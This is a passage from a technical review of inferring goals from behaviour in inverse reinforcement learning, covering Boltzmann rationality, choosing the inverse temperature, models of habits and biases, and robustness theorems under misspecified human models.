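Inferring both the planner and the rewards from behaviour requires further assumptions, since a sufficiently strange planner can make any reward fit any behaviour. Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on every map, and tried adding each of two other assumptions. In one version, the observer was given the rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 maps and learned the planner from those. In the other, it was given no rewards, but started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Without this starting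 point, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, partly because an agent that pursues a reward behaves exactly like one that avoids the opposite reward.

The experiments used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned when acting on the inferred rewards. The first three methods use a neural network, and the fourth uses an exact planning algorithm.

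| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes Boltzmann rationality | Network learns planner from known rewards | Exact planner assumes near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Impatient | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Impatient and noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

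An "impatient" agent here is one that discounts hyperbolically and does not foresee that it will give in to temptation later. Among the networks, learning the planner did best on average. The version without known rewards averaged 86.4, which was also better than both fixed assumptions.

Yet the gains were small compared with the loss from replacing the exact planner with a network, which was about 11 percentage points for optimal demonstrators. For impatient demonstrators without noise, the exact planner did better than the network that had learned their bias, even though the planner relied on the wrong model of their behavior. Shah and colleagues suspect that these demonstrators usually reached the best square, so the observer could find the most important reward without modeling the bias. Learning the bias helped most when demonstrators were both impatient and noisy.

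Chan and colleagues also attribute the modest gains to the network's inaccuracy. Their tests used the exact model of each bias and found large improvements, which suggests that better planners could make learning the bias more worthwhile. Both sets of results come from small simulated problems, and learning from thousands of complete policies is rarely possible with real people.

### Treating errors as habits

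Another approach assumes only that people are consistent, without specifying what causes a bias. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes the longer route A four days in a row. If we know that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann-rational model still predicts the shortest route, B, on the fifth day, because it treats the choices as independent.

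Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Better policies are more probable, but a person who has a slightly bad policy keeps it. Each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies, so four days on route A make route A the likely choice for the fifth.

Allowing for repeated biases could make a large difference to goal inference. Suppose a courier has a fixed habit of going either east or west, and β sets the probability of the western habit at 0.27 for a courier bound for the bakery in the east and 0.73 for one bound for the post office in the west. After ten trips west, the odds in favour of the post office are 2.7 to 1, the same as after one trip, because the other nine only confirm the habit. The Boltzmann-rational model at β = 1 would put the odds at 22,000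 to 1.

There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a random vector into a policy. The training rewarded policies that earned a high return and differed from one another. They then trained a second network on thousands of simulated episodes to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the method on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on data from other human players, although the only human data it used were the player's own earlier actions in an episode of less than three minutes. When they used the models to train a robot partner for a simulated human, the partner based on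 the new model did better in every kitchen.

The players' goal was known in these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring unknown rewards to future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known is unlikely to find the reward when it is unknown. Their model still assumes that people are close to optimal, so a habit that greatly reduces reward has a low probability under the formula. An observer using the model might therefore still mistake severe short-sightedness for a different goal.

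### Modelling attention or imitating each goal

If the observer knows what causes a bias, a more specific model can predict when the bias will appear. Attention-aware inverse planning, which Banerjee and colleagues used to study drivers who overlook ice, uses such a model. The simulated driver selects a set of objects to think about. The driver is more likely to select a set if planning with it leads to good driving, if it contains few objects, and if it fits the driver's attentional biases. A moderate bias against noticing ice makes the driver cross one patch, and a strong one makes the driver cross two and risk sliding into parked cars.

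The researchers also tested the method on a larger scale, using ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases in which vehicles they noticed, based on how those vehicles were moving. From 80 trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered these biases reliably. However, it was given the drivers' rewards and a list of the possible biases, and each driver attended to the same objects throughout a trip. The researchers have not tested it on human driving.

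An observer who only wants to know which of a few goals an agent is pursuing can avoid modelling the bias. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) train a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating agents known to have that goal. They then pick the goal whose policy best predicts a new agent's first few actions.

For example, a person can reach a grocery shop in the north-east by going north and then east, or east and then north. The routes are equally long, but the person always goes north first, through a park. The person's workplace is in the south-east. If the person sets off east, a model that assumes optimal choice will rate both destinations equally likely, while one trained on the person's earlier walks will predict the workplace.

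Elhadad and colleagues built a grid version of this example and gave each method the first 20 to 40% of a trip. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed goals and false alarms and is 1 for perfect recognition. All three versions of their method scored 1, while a method that learns an optimal policy for each goal scored 0.3 to 0.5. The perfect scores are less impressive because the simulated agent had one preferred route to each goal, and their method had already been given that route.

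The advantage was smaller in a test where agents made unnecessary turns. With six candidate goals and 10% of the trip visible, the new method scored 0.42 to 0.47, depending on the version, and the older one scored 0.31. With only two goals and still 10% visible, the older method scored 0.83 and the best new version scored 0.80. The older method also did better when agents behaved optimally, there were few goals and little of the trip was visible.

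The method needs demonstrations labelled with the right goal, a complete list of goals, a separate policy for each goal and an environment that stays the same. It also does not explain why the agent behaves as it does. A person who always walks through the park may do so out of habit or because they enjoy it, and the learned policy predicts the same walk in both cases. An observer can use the policy to predict where the person is going, but one who wants to know what the person values still has to decide whether walking through the park reflects a bias or a goal.

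## Setting the inverse temperature

The inverse temperature β determines how much each action counts as evidence. If β is too high, a few unlucky choices can make an observer nearly certain of the wrong goal. If it is too low, even a long record of consistent behaviour hardly changes the posterior.

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between options A and B. One candidate goal values A at 1 and B at 0, and the other values them the other way round. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of the A goal by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. After nA choices of A and nB choices of B, the odds in favour of the A goal are

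exp(β(nA − nB))

The table shows the result if the agent picks A seven times and B three times.

| β | Probability of picking the better option | Odds in favour of the A goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 30 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 163,000 to 1 |

The middle value, ln(7/3), fits best if the agent has the A goal, because the model then predicts the observed 70% share of A choices. At β = 3, an agent would make three or more mistakes in ten choices only about 1% of the time, so the value that gives the most extreme odds also predicts the choices worst.

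The evidence favours the A goal at all three values of β, but the choice of β can still change which goal the observer ends up thinking is more likely. If the observer began by thinking the B goal was 20 times as likely as the A goal, B would still lead by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.5, but A would lead by 1.5 to 1 at β = 0.85.

β can also change the winner when mistakes differ in size. Suppose a courier makes ten choices, nine of which are better for reaching the bakery by one unit and one of which is worse by three. The observer compares the bakery with having no preference at all. At β = 0.5 the odds favour the bakery by 2.6 to 1, but at β = 5 they favour indifference by 3,400 to 1. A right choice can never have a probability above 1, so nine of them can add only so much support. The probability of the one large mistake keeps falling towards zero as β grows.

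### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, find that overestimating β usually does more harm than underestimating it. Part of their explanation is that a choice's probability under the true goal is at most exp(−β × shortfall), where the shortfall is how much worse the choice is than the best option. A high β therefore makes the true goal look very unlikely after a mistake.

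They also argue that a low β is safe when the agent is perfect, because the true goal then fits the agent's choices best whatever β is. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax, and the claim is not true in general, since a goal that favours the same option by a wider margin fits the choice even better. The claim does hold for the A and B goals, where a right choice is more likely under the true goal than under the other at any positive β.

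Five choices between A and B illustrate the asymmetry. An agent with a true β of 0.5 picks the worse option at least three times out of five about 28% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 3 will then favour the wrong goal by at least 20 to 1, while one who uses the correct β may favour it by as little as 1.6 to 1. If the agent's true β is 3 and it makes five right choices, an observer who assumes 0.5 will still favour the right goal, but far too cautiously, at 12 to 1 instead of 3.3 million to 1.

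Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations in 10-by-10 grids with squares of four colours. A reward function gave each colour a value. The overall size of the four values was fixed, so rescaling the reward could not compensate for a wrong β. The observer received five pieces of feedback of one type: demonstrated paths, choices between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a moving robot. One version of the observer used β = 1. Another first estimated β from feedback about four known reward functions.

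When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the default led to much higher regret than the estimated β, which did about as well as the true β. When they were less noisy, the default added little regret but caused larger errors in the inferred reward values. Underestimating β is therefore more harmful for an observer who wants to know what someone values than for one who only needs a good policy.

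The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, who chose with β = 1 according to their own distorted values. The default β matched the noise in their choices but was still too high for how closely their behaviour followed the true reward. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on the best moment of a path, average regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. For short-sighted people, lowering the default to 0.5 brought the results closer to those of the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

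Fitting β did not help with optimistic or pessimistic people, because the β that best described them varied from one reward function to another. An estimate from known rewards therefore did not apply to new ones. Under some strong biases, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well. This happened even for extremely short-sighted people, whose behaviour the softmax could match almost perfectly, so a close fit did not mean the observer had found the right reward.

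In a user study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions that the researchers had shown them. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key. Fitting β on the other four rewards, instead of using a default of 1, improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the program also chose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 35 trials came from only seven people.

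The best kind of feedback to ask for depends on β. A demonstration from a careful person (high β) is informative because it picks out one path from all the possible ones. A careless person (low β) will probably demonstrate one of the many paths that reveal little, so the program can learn more by asking them to choose between two well-selected paths.

More recent simulations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) support the same advice. The researchers combined four true values of β with four assumed ones in grid worlds, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. Underestimating β slightly generally worked better than overestimating it, and with little data, assuming a β below the true one worked best. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves a similar result about choice sets. In the worst case, a robot learns the wrong reward if it overestimates what a person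 can do, and learns nothing if it underestimates it.

Setting β too low can also cause an observer to miss a goal that the agent always pursues. At β = 0.1, ten choices in a row for the same option favour the corresponding goal by only 2.7 to 1. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in β alone preserves the ranking of policies, but their result assumes unlimited data, so it is little help when the observer has seen only ten choices.

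### What a low fitted β can mean

Fitting β to the data avoids an arbitrary choice, but it is not always clear what the fitted value measures. Suppose an observer thinks an agent wants to answer two-choice questions correctly, and the agent gets 60% of them right. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best-fitting β is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Several different kinds of agent could have produced that score, and they would all be assigned the same β.

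| Explanation | How the agent could get 60% right |
|---|---|
| Random behaviour | It knows every answer but slips on 40% of the questions |
| Hard task | It knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest |
| Wrong choice set | It never notices the right answer on 40% of the questions |
| Wrong belief model | It is confident of the wrong answer on 40% of the questions |
| Missing goal | It always picks the shorter answer, which is right 60% of the time |

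β is supposed to describe only errors that come from random behaviour. The agent that prefers short answers is perfectly consistent, so it would have an infinite β if the observer had considered the right goal. If the observer looks only at the overall score, more questions of the same kind will make the estimate of 0.41 more precise without showing which explanation is correct.

In Ghosal and colleagues' user study, for example, participants demonstrated a hard task. They knew the reward and had no reason to avoid it, so their errors came largely from the awkward controls and the time pressure. An observer who interpreted a low β as a lack of interest in the reward would have misjudged them.

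If an agent gets fewer than half of the answers right, the best-fitting β is negative. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow negative values when they model people's votes on a language model's answers. They interpret a negative β as a sign of inexpert or adversarial judgement, but a voter who wants something else could also produce one.

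### Detecting that the true goal is missing

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a low β as a sign of hypothesis-space misspecification, which means that the true goal is not among the candidates. An ordinary posterior does not reveal this error.

The robot infers the goal and β together, treating each combination as a separate hypothesis. It raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every goal. The candidate goals all have the same overall size so that their β values can be compared.

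The researchers tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop. The candidate goals were 19 mixtures of moving efficiently, staying near the table and avoiding the laptop, and β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people demonstrated each task by guiding the arm by hand.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
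|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Correct goal and high β for 10 of the 12 people | Correct goal, fairly high β |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, low β | No clear goal, very low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Avoiding the laptop with high β for some people, no clear goal for others | Low β, slightly favouring the laptop |
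| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Unclear | Correct goal, fairly high β |

The first two tasks went as the researchers had hoped. In the third, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred a spurious goal with high confidence. In the fourth, the best path by the robot's formula dropped straight to table height, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked like noise to the robot, even though the goal was on its list.

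Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to corrections, where a person pushes the robot's arm as it moves. The robot estimates β by comparing the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change something else. In tests with another 12 people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the push was meant to change a feature in the model (p = 0.0017).

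In a further study, 12 people corrected a robot that either learned fully from every push or learned less from pushes with a low estimated β. When people tried to turn the cup upright and the robot had no feature for the cup's angle, the robot that learned fully from every push wrongly changed how close it stayed to the table. Estimating β reduced regret when the relevant feature was missing (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when it was included. Participants noticed less unwanted learning in the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense because a robot can't learn what a person wants by ignoring the correction.

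An observer cannot tell from a low β whether a goal is missing from the list or the behavioural model is wrong, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. A high β can also be misleading, especially when the list of goals is long. Suppose an observer has 1,000 candidate goals unrelated to the agent's real one, and each is equally likely to favour either option in each of ten choices. On average, about one of them will match all ten choices by chance and get a very high β. Collecting more varied behaviour makes such coincidences less likely.

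### Letting β vary

Many models use the same β for every person and every choice. Some give each annotator a separate value, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this can still be too restrictive, because the same person may judge some types of prompt much more reliably than others.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function of the state, so a person can be skilled in some situations and clumsy in others. The model multiplies each state's cost by that state's β, and behaviour depends only on the product. If a courier keeps walking through puddles on one street, the observer cannot tell whether the courier is careless there or does not mind those puddles. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a goal but have different strengths. The method recovered the right parameters in a small simulated grid, but Lerner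 did not run the planned tests on human data.

In Liu and colleagues' model, β depends on information about the annotator, such as age. Their algorithm alternates between updating its estimate of the reward with β fixed and updating its estimate of β with the reward fixed. One part of the function for β has to be known in advance, because reversing the signs of both the reward and β would fit the votes equally well but make the experts look like adversaries. Without that part, neither the sign of the reward nor the reliability of the annotators can be determined from the votes alone.

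### Setting β for each vote

The method in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a paper from May 2026, lowers β for votes that a language model judges to be biased. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, the formula is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. For the larger of two datasets, which has about 29,000 questions, the researchers set θ to 0.4 and k to 30. β is then 0.998 if D is 0.2, and 0.002 if D is 0.6, so the method comes close to discarding every vote that the judge finds suspicious.

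For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with one that a cognitive bias would favour. A well-known example describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. The table shows how often Mistral-7B gave the correct answer after training on different mixtures of simulated votes from the larger dataset.

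| Biased votes for each correct vote | β fixed at 1 | β set for each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The smaller dataset has 205 questions about eight biases. With three biased votes for each correct one, the new method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the model before training, but the difference was not significant with only 21 test questions. On the larger dataset, training improved another language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training on the larger dataset did not significantly change Mistral-7B's accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

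The judge has to assess the chosen answer, not just the question. In a test on the smaller dataset, basing β on the answer gave 54.6% correct, while basing it only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias gave 9.4%, no better than a fixed β. If β depends only on the question, it is equally low for biased and correct votes, so the biased majority still determines the result. Assessing the answer lets the votes of people who avoided the bias keep their weight.

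The method also needs some correct answers to start with. On the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k. They have not tested the method on votes from real annotators.

The paper notes that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer may be paternalistic. This risk is smaller for the Linda question, which has a right answer, than for questions of taste or values. If the judge mistakes an unusual preference for a bias, it will set β close to zero for the votes that express it, and the preference will almost disappear from the inferred reward.

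## How much model error goal inference can tolerate

Fitting β or modelling a bias can make a behavioural model more accurate, but not exact. Skalse and Abate point out in their long November 2024 paper that a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their actions would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. So an observer needs to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred goal is wrong too.

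### Two standards for a correct goal

As before, g is the rule that turns the agent's true goal R\* into a policy, and f is the rule that the observer assumes. The observer infers a goal R_h that satisfies

f(R_h) = g(R\*)

With unlimited data, any gap between R_h and R\* comes from the difference between f and g, or from goals that are indistinguishable under f.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate use two standards for calling R_h correct. Two goals have the same optimal policies if every policy that earns the most under one also earns the most under the other. They have the same ranking of policies if, for any two policies, whichever earns more under one goal also earns more under the other. Suppose a courier can take three roads, worth 3, 2 and 0 under one goal and 3, 0 and 2 under another. The goals have the same optimal policy but different rankings. If the first road closes, the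 second road is best under the first goal and the third road is best under the other.

Skalse and Abate prove that two goals have the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by three kinds of change. These are multiplying the reward by a positive number, applying potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

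By either standard, f is robust to g if every R_h that solves the equation is correct, whatever the true goal is. The definition also requires that f gives correct answers when the agent really follows f, and that f can produce every policy that g can. Without this last condition, the observer might see behaviour that is impossible under the model, and the result would depend on how the particular algorithm handles it.

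### What the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can work out differences in action values directly from the policy:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = (1/β) × log(P(a|s) / P(b|s))

The most likely action in each state therefore gets the highest inferred value. The observer then needs a reward that produces these values, and one always exists: R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′). Under this reward, the optimal actions are exactly the ones the agent takes most often.

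It follows that the observer finds the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and whose most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones. Skalse and Abate prove this, and also prove that there is no such guarantee for any other kind of agent. The theorem doesn't cover agents that never take some actions, but Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms to treat those actions as very unlikely rather than impossible.

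The guarantee covers agents whose errors are quite different from those the softmax predicts. Suppose the courier with three roads picks one at random on 30% of trips and otherwise takes the best. The courier then takes the best road 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At β = 1, the observer infers that the best road is worth log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 more than either of the others. The observer identifies the best road correctly but wrongly infers that the other two are equally good, when one is worth 2 and the other 0.

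Systematic biases often fall outside the guarantee because they can make an agent's most likely action suboptimal. This happens when habit makes an agent pick the worse option 60% of the time, or when an agent never considers the best option. "Optimal" is defined by the observer's discount factor and transition function, so an impatient courier who usually takes a small nearby reward may also fall outside the guarantee.

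Even an agent that follows another standard model can fail the condition. Suppose going left leads to one delivery worth 2, and going right leads to a choice between two deliveries worth 1.5 each, so left is optimal. At β = 1, a maximum causal entropy agent assigns extra value to having more options. It values going right at log(2 × exp(1.5)) = 2.19 and goes right 55% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that something on the right is worth more than 2.

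| Observer's model | Finds the right optimal policies | Finds the right ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is correct and the agent shows every optimal action | Not even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the agent's most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones | If the only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy | For some misspecified agents, with no simple description of which | If the only error is in the weight on entropy |

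### Why a wrong inverse temperature does so little harm here

β and the reward scale affect choices only through their product. If the agent's inverse temperature is β₁ and the observer assumes β₂, the goal R_h = (β₁/β₂) × R\* fits the behaviour exactly. The observer therefore infers the true goal multiplied by a positive number, apart from changes that never affect the ranking.

This is compatible with the finding that overestimating β can make an observer nearly certain of the wrong goal, because the harmful cases had little data and goals of a fixed size. When an observer compares a goal worth 1 with a goal worth 0 and can't rescale either, the equation may have no solution among the listed goals. A wrong β then changes which listed goal fits best.

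The scale of the inferred rewards also matters to anyone who weighs the agent's goal against other things. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, every reward looks twice as large as it is. In November 2026, Villin and colleagues bounded one loss caused by a wrong β for agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model. They count the bonus for randomising as part of the return, so an agent whose β differs from the assumed one is slightly suboptimal by the observer's measure. For small mismatches, the loss is at most a constant times (β₁/β₂ − 1)². This bound is 0.01 times the constant if β₁ is 10% higher than β₂, and 0.25 times if it is 50% higher.

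### Small errors that can reverse a goal

Requiring exactly the same ranking treats a slight error like a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this requirement with a distance between goals. To remove anything that shaping or moving reward between results could have added, they replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only in those ways. They then scale this smallest function to length 1. The STARC distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their scaled versions.

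The distance is 0 if two goals rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in exactly the opposite order. Any goal is 0.5 away from complete indifference. If the distance is small, optimising R_h instead of R\* loses little even in the worst case, and if it is large, doing so loses a lot for some policies. For the courier who sometimes picks a road at random, the distance between the true and inferred goals is 0.35 if the same choice comes up repeatedly. A model is ε-robust if R_h is always within a distance ε of R\*.

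The first error they consider is a small change in the agent's policy. They prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the change. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models are both continuous.

For example, at β = 1, a courier who values east 0.02 more than west goes east 50.5% of the time, and one who values west 0.02 more goes east 49.5% of the time. These goals are opposites, but a habit that changes one choice in a hundred is enough to make one look like the other. An observer who estimates the policy from a limited number of choices can make an error of that size even without any bias.

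The theorem still holds if very small rewards are excluded, because a large shaping term can bring a reward function up to any required size without affecting behaviour. The part that does affect behaviour can still be tiny. A better restriction sets a minimum and a maximum size for that part. Different goals within those limits always lead to different Boltzmann-rational policies, and goals that are far apart can't have arbitrarily similar policies. A sufficiently small change in policy can then cause only a small error in the inferred goal. For example, if a courier goes east 73% of the time, a habit would have to change 23 choices in a hundred before the observer saw no preference for east.

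### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Errors in the discount factor cause a different problem. Suppose a courier can go to a customer directly or through a kiosk, and dislikes the kiosk by 1 unit. The courier's discount factor is 0.95, but the observer assumes 0.9. The table compares the true goal with an alternative, assuming nothing else on either route matters.

| | Reward on entering the kiosk | Reward on leaving it one step later | Value of the detour at 0.9 | Value of the detour at 0.95 |
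|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Other goal | −91 | +100 | −1 | +4 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the model predicts the same behaviour for both goals, so the observer may infer either. But with the courier's real discount factor, the second goal makes the detour worthwhile, so a planner that used that goal would send the courier to the kiosk.

A more accurate discount factor does not remove the problem, because the other goal can involve larger rewards. If the observer assumes 0.949, rewards of −9,491 and +10,000 make the detour worth −1 to the observer and +9 to the courier. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. The proof applies to every model that ignores potential shaping, including all three standard ones, and to every environment where actions make a difference.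 Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so some error is likely.

The second goal in the table is strange, and a prior that favours small rewards would avoid it. Extra knowledge about the reward can also exclude it. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition, from van der Laan and colleagues, under which only one reward function fits: the observer must know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. If the observer knows that waiting is always possible and earns nothing, it can reject the second goal, because that goal fits the courier's behaviour only if each step of waiting in the kiosk earns 10.

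More ordinary goals can also lead to inference errors if a gain now nearly cancels a cost later. Suppose the courier turns down a loan of 93 units that costs 100 units one step later. With the courier's discount factor of 0.95, the loan is worth 93 − 95 = −2. An observer who assumes 0.9 values it at +3, and so has to explain the refusal with a spurious goal, such as a dislike of borrowing worth 5 units.

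Skalse and Abate prove a similar theorem about the transition function. Their example is a grid where the agent can choose to move up, down, left or right, and leaving one edge brings it back on the opposite edge. On slippery ground, choosing right moves the agent right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other actions work the same way. The rewards below depend only on the agent's direction of movement.

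| Movement | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |

On slippery ground, pressing right earns an average of 1 under both goals, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Pressing left earns −1, and the other two buttons earn nothing. An observer who wrongly thinks the ground is slippery therefore can't tell the goals apart, even though they are opposites on firm ground, where the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

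All of these theorems are about worst cases. A single pair of distant goals that the model confuses rules out a guarantee, even if the model handles almost every other goal well. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting attention to plausible goals. The inferred goal is close to the true one with a probability of at least 95% if the true goal has a 95% probability of belonging to some set, the model is robust for every goal in that set, and the observer always chooses from the set when a goal in it explains the behaviour. Choosing such a set requires knowledge that the behaviour doesn't provide.

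### When a better model gives a better goal

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer knows the form of the reward function and has to find its parameters, θ, such as the value of reaching a certain square. The observer picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's policy and the policy the model predicts for the agent's true goal.

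The first result is negative and applies to actions that vary continuously. For any dataset, any assumed model and any small amount of error, there is an agent whose policy differs from the model by less than that amount and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. Yet the squared error in the parameters inferred for that agent is more than half of the largest possible.

In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It values low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The observer sees it pick 1 and infers a θ close to 1. But this agent's θ is close to 0, and it has a bias that makes it greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the agent hardly ever picks a number from it, so the agent's policy is almost the same as the model's, and real data from the agent would hardly ever look like the observer's data. The example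 works only if the bias is at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see.

Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

With unlimited data, the bound follows from the shape of that curve. The observer infers the θ that minimizes the model's divergence from the agent's policy. Because of the curvature, the divergence at the true θ is higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two values. The divergence at the true θ is the model's error, and divergence is never negative, so this increase can't exceed the model's error. Hong and colleagues also state the bound for limited data, but one step of their proof treats the agent's actions as if they came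 from the inferred goal, so the version for unlimited data is more secure.

The bound is tighter when c is larger. Suppose an agent chooses between two options at β = 1, and θ is the difference in their values. The curvature is then P(1 − P), where P is the probability of picking the first option. If θ is known to lie between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, and a model error of 0.01 nats limits the error in θ to 0.44. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.7. This is because an agent with a strong preference almost always picks the same option, so its choices give little information about how strong the preference is.

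Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Seeing the agent go up then supports two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could move the best fit from one range to the other.

They also prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor or transition function. But the constants are very large. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the formula gives an upper bound of 80 nats. Even a model that picks among the four actions uniformly at random has a KL divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.4 nats.

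### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that small errors can be harmless. They simulated agents in three 8-by-4 grids, each with a goal square worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Some squares contained lava, where the agent got stuck and earned nothing, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer inferred the goal square's value by assuming that the agent was noisily optimal. The agents actually either underestimated the chance of an unintended move or discounted the future too heavily. The inferred value became less accurate as these biases grew, but it stayed accurate when the KL divergence was small.

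The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 actions. Some of the simulated players misjudged the power of the thrusters, and others had not finished learning the game.

For a test with human data, the researchers recorded 10 people playing with simpler controls and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to account for gravity properly and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitated human play in different proportions. The inferred landing pad got closer to the real one as the human share increased.

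In all of these tests, the observer had to infer only one number. The models in the human test also improved in a straight line from near-optimal play to the exact human policy. Real improvements to a model are less orderly, since a researcher may correct only one of two biases that had been cancelling each other out. And because the program imitated all ten people together, the test provides little evidence of how well the method handles one person's habits.

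### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error in the goal. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for going east are numerically close but represent opposite goals, while rewards of 1 and 1,000 are far apart but rank policies the same way. This is a serious objection to the bound as a general guarantee, but it matters less for the landing pad, where a small error in the number is also a small error in the goal.

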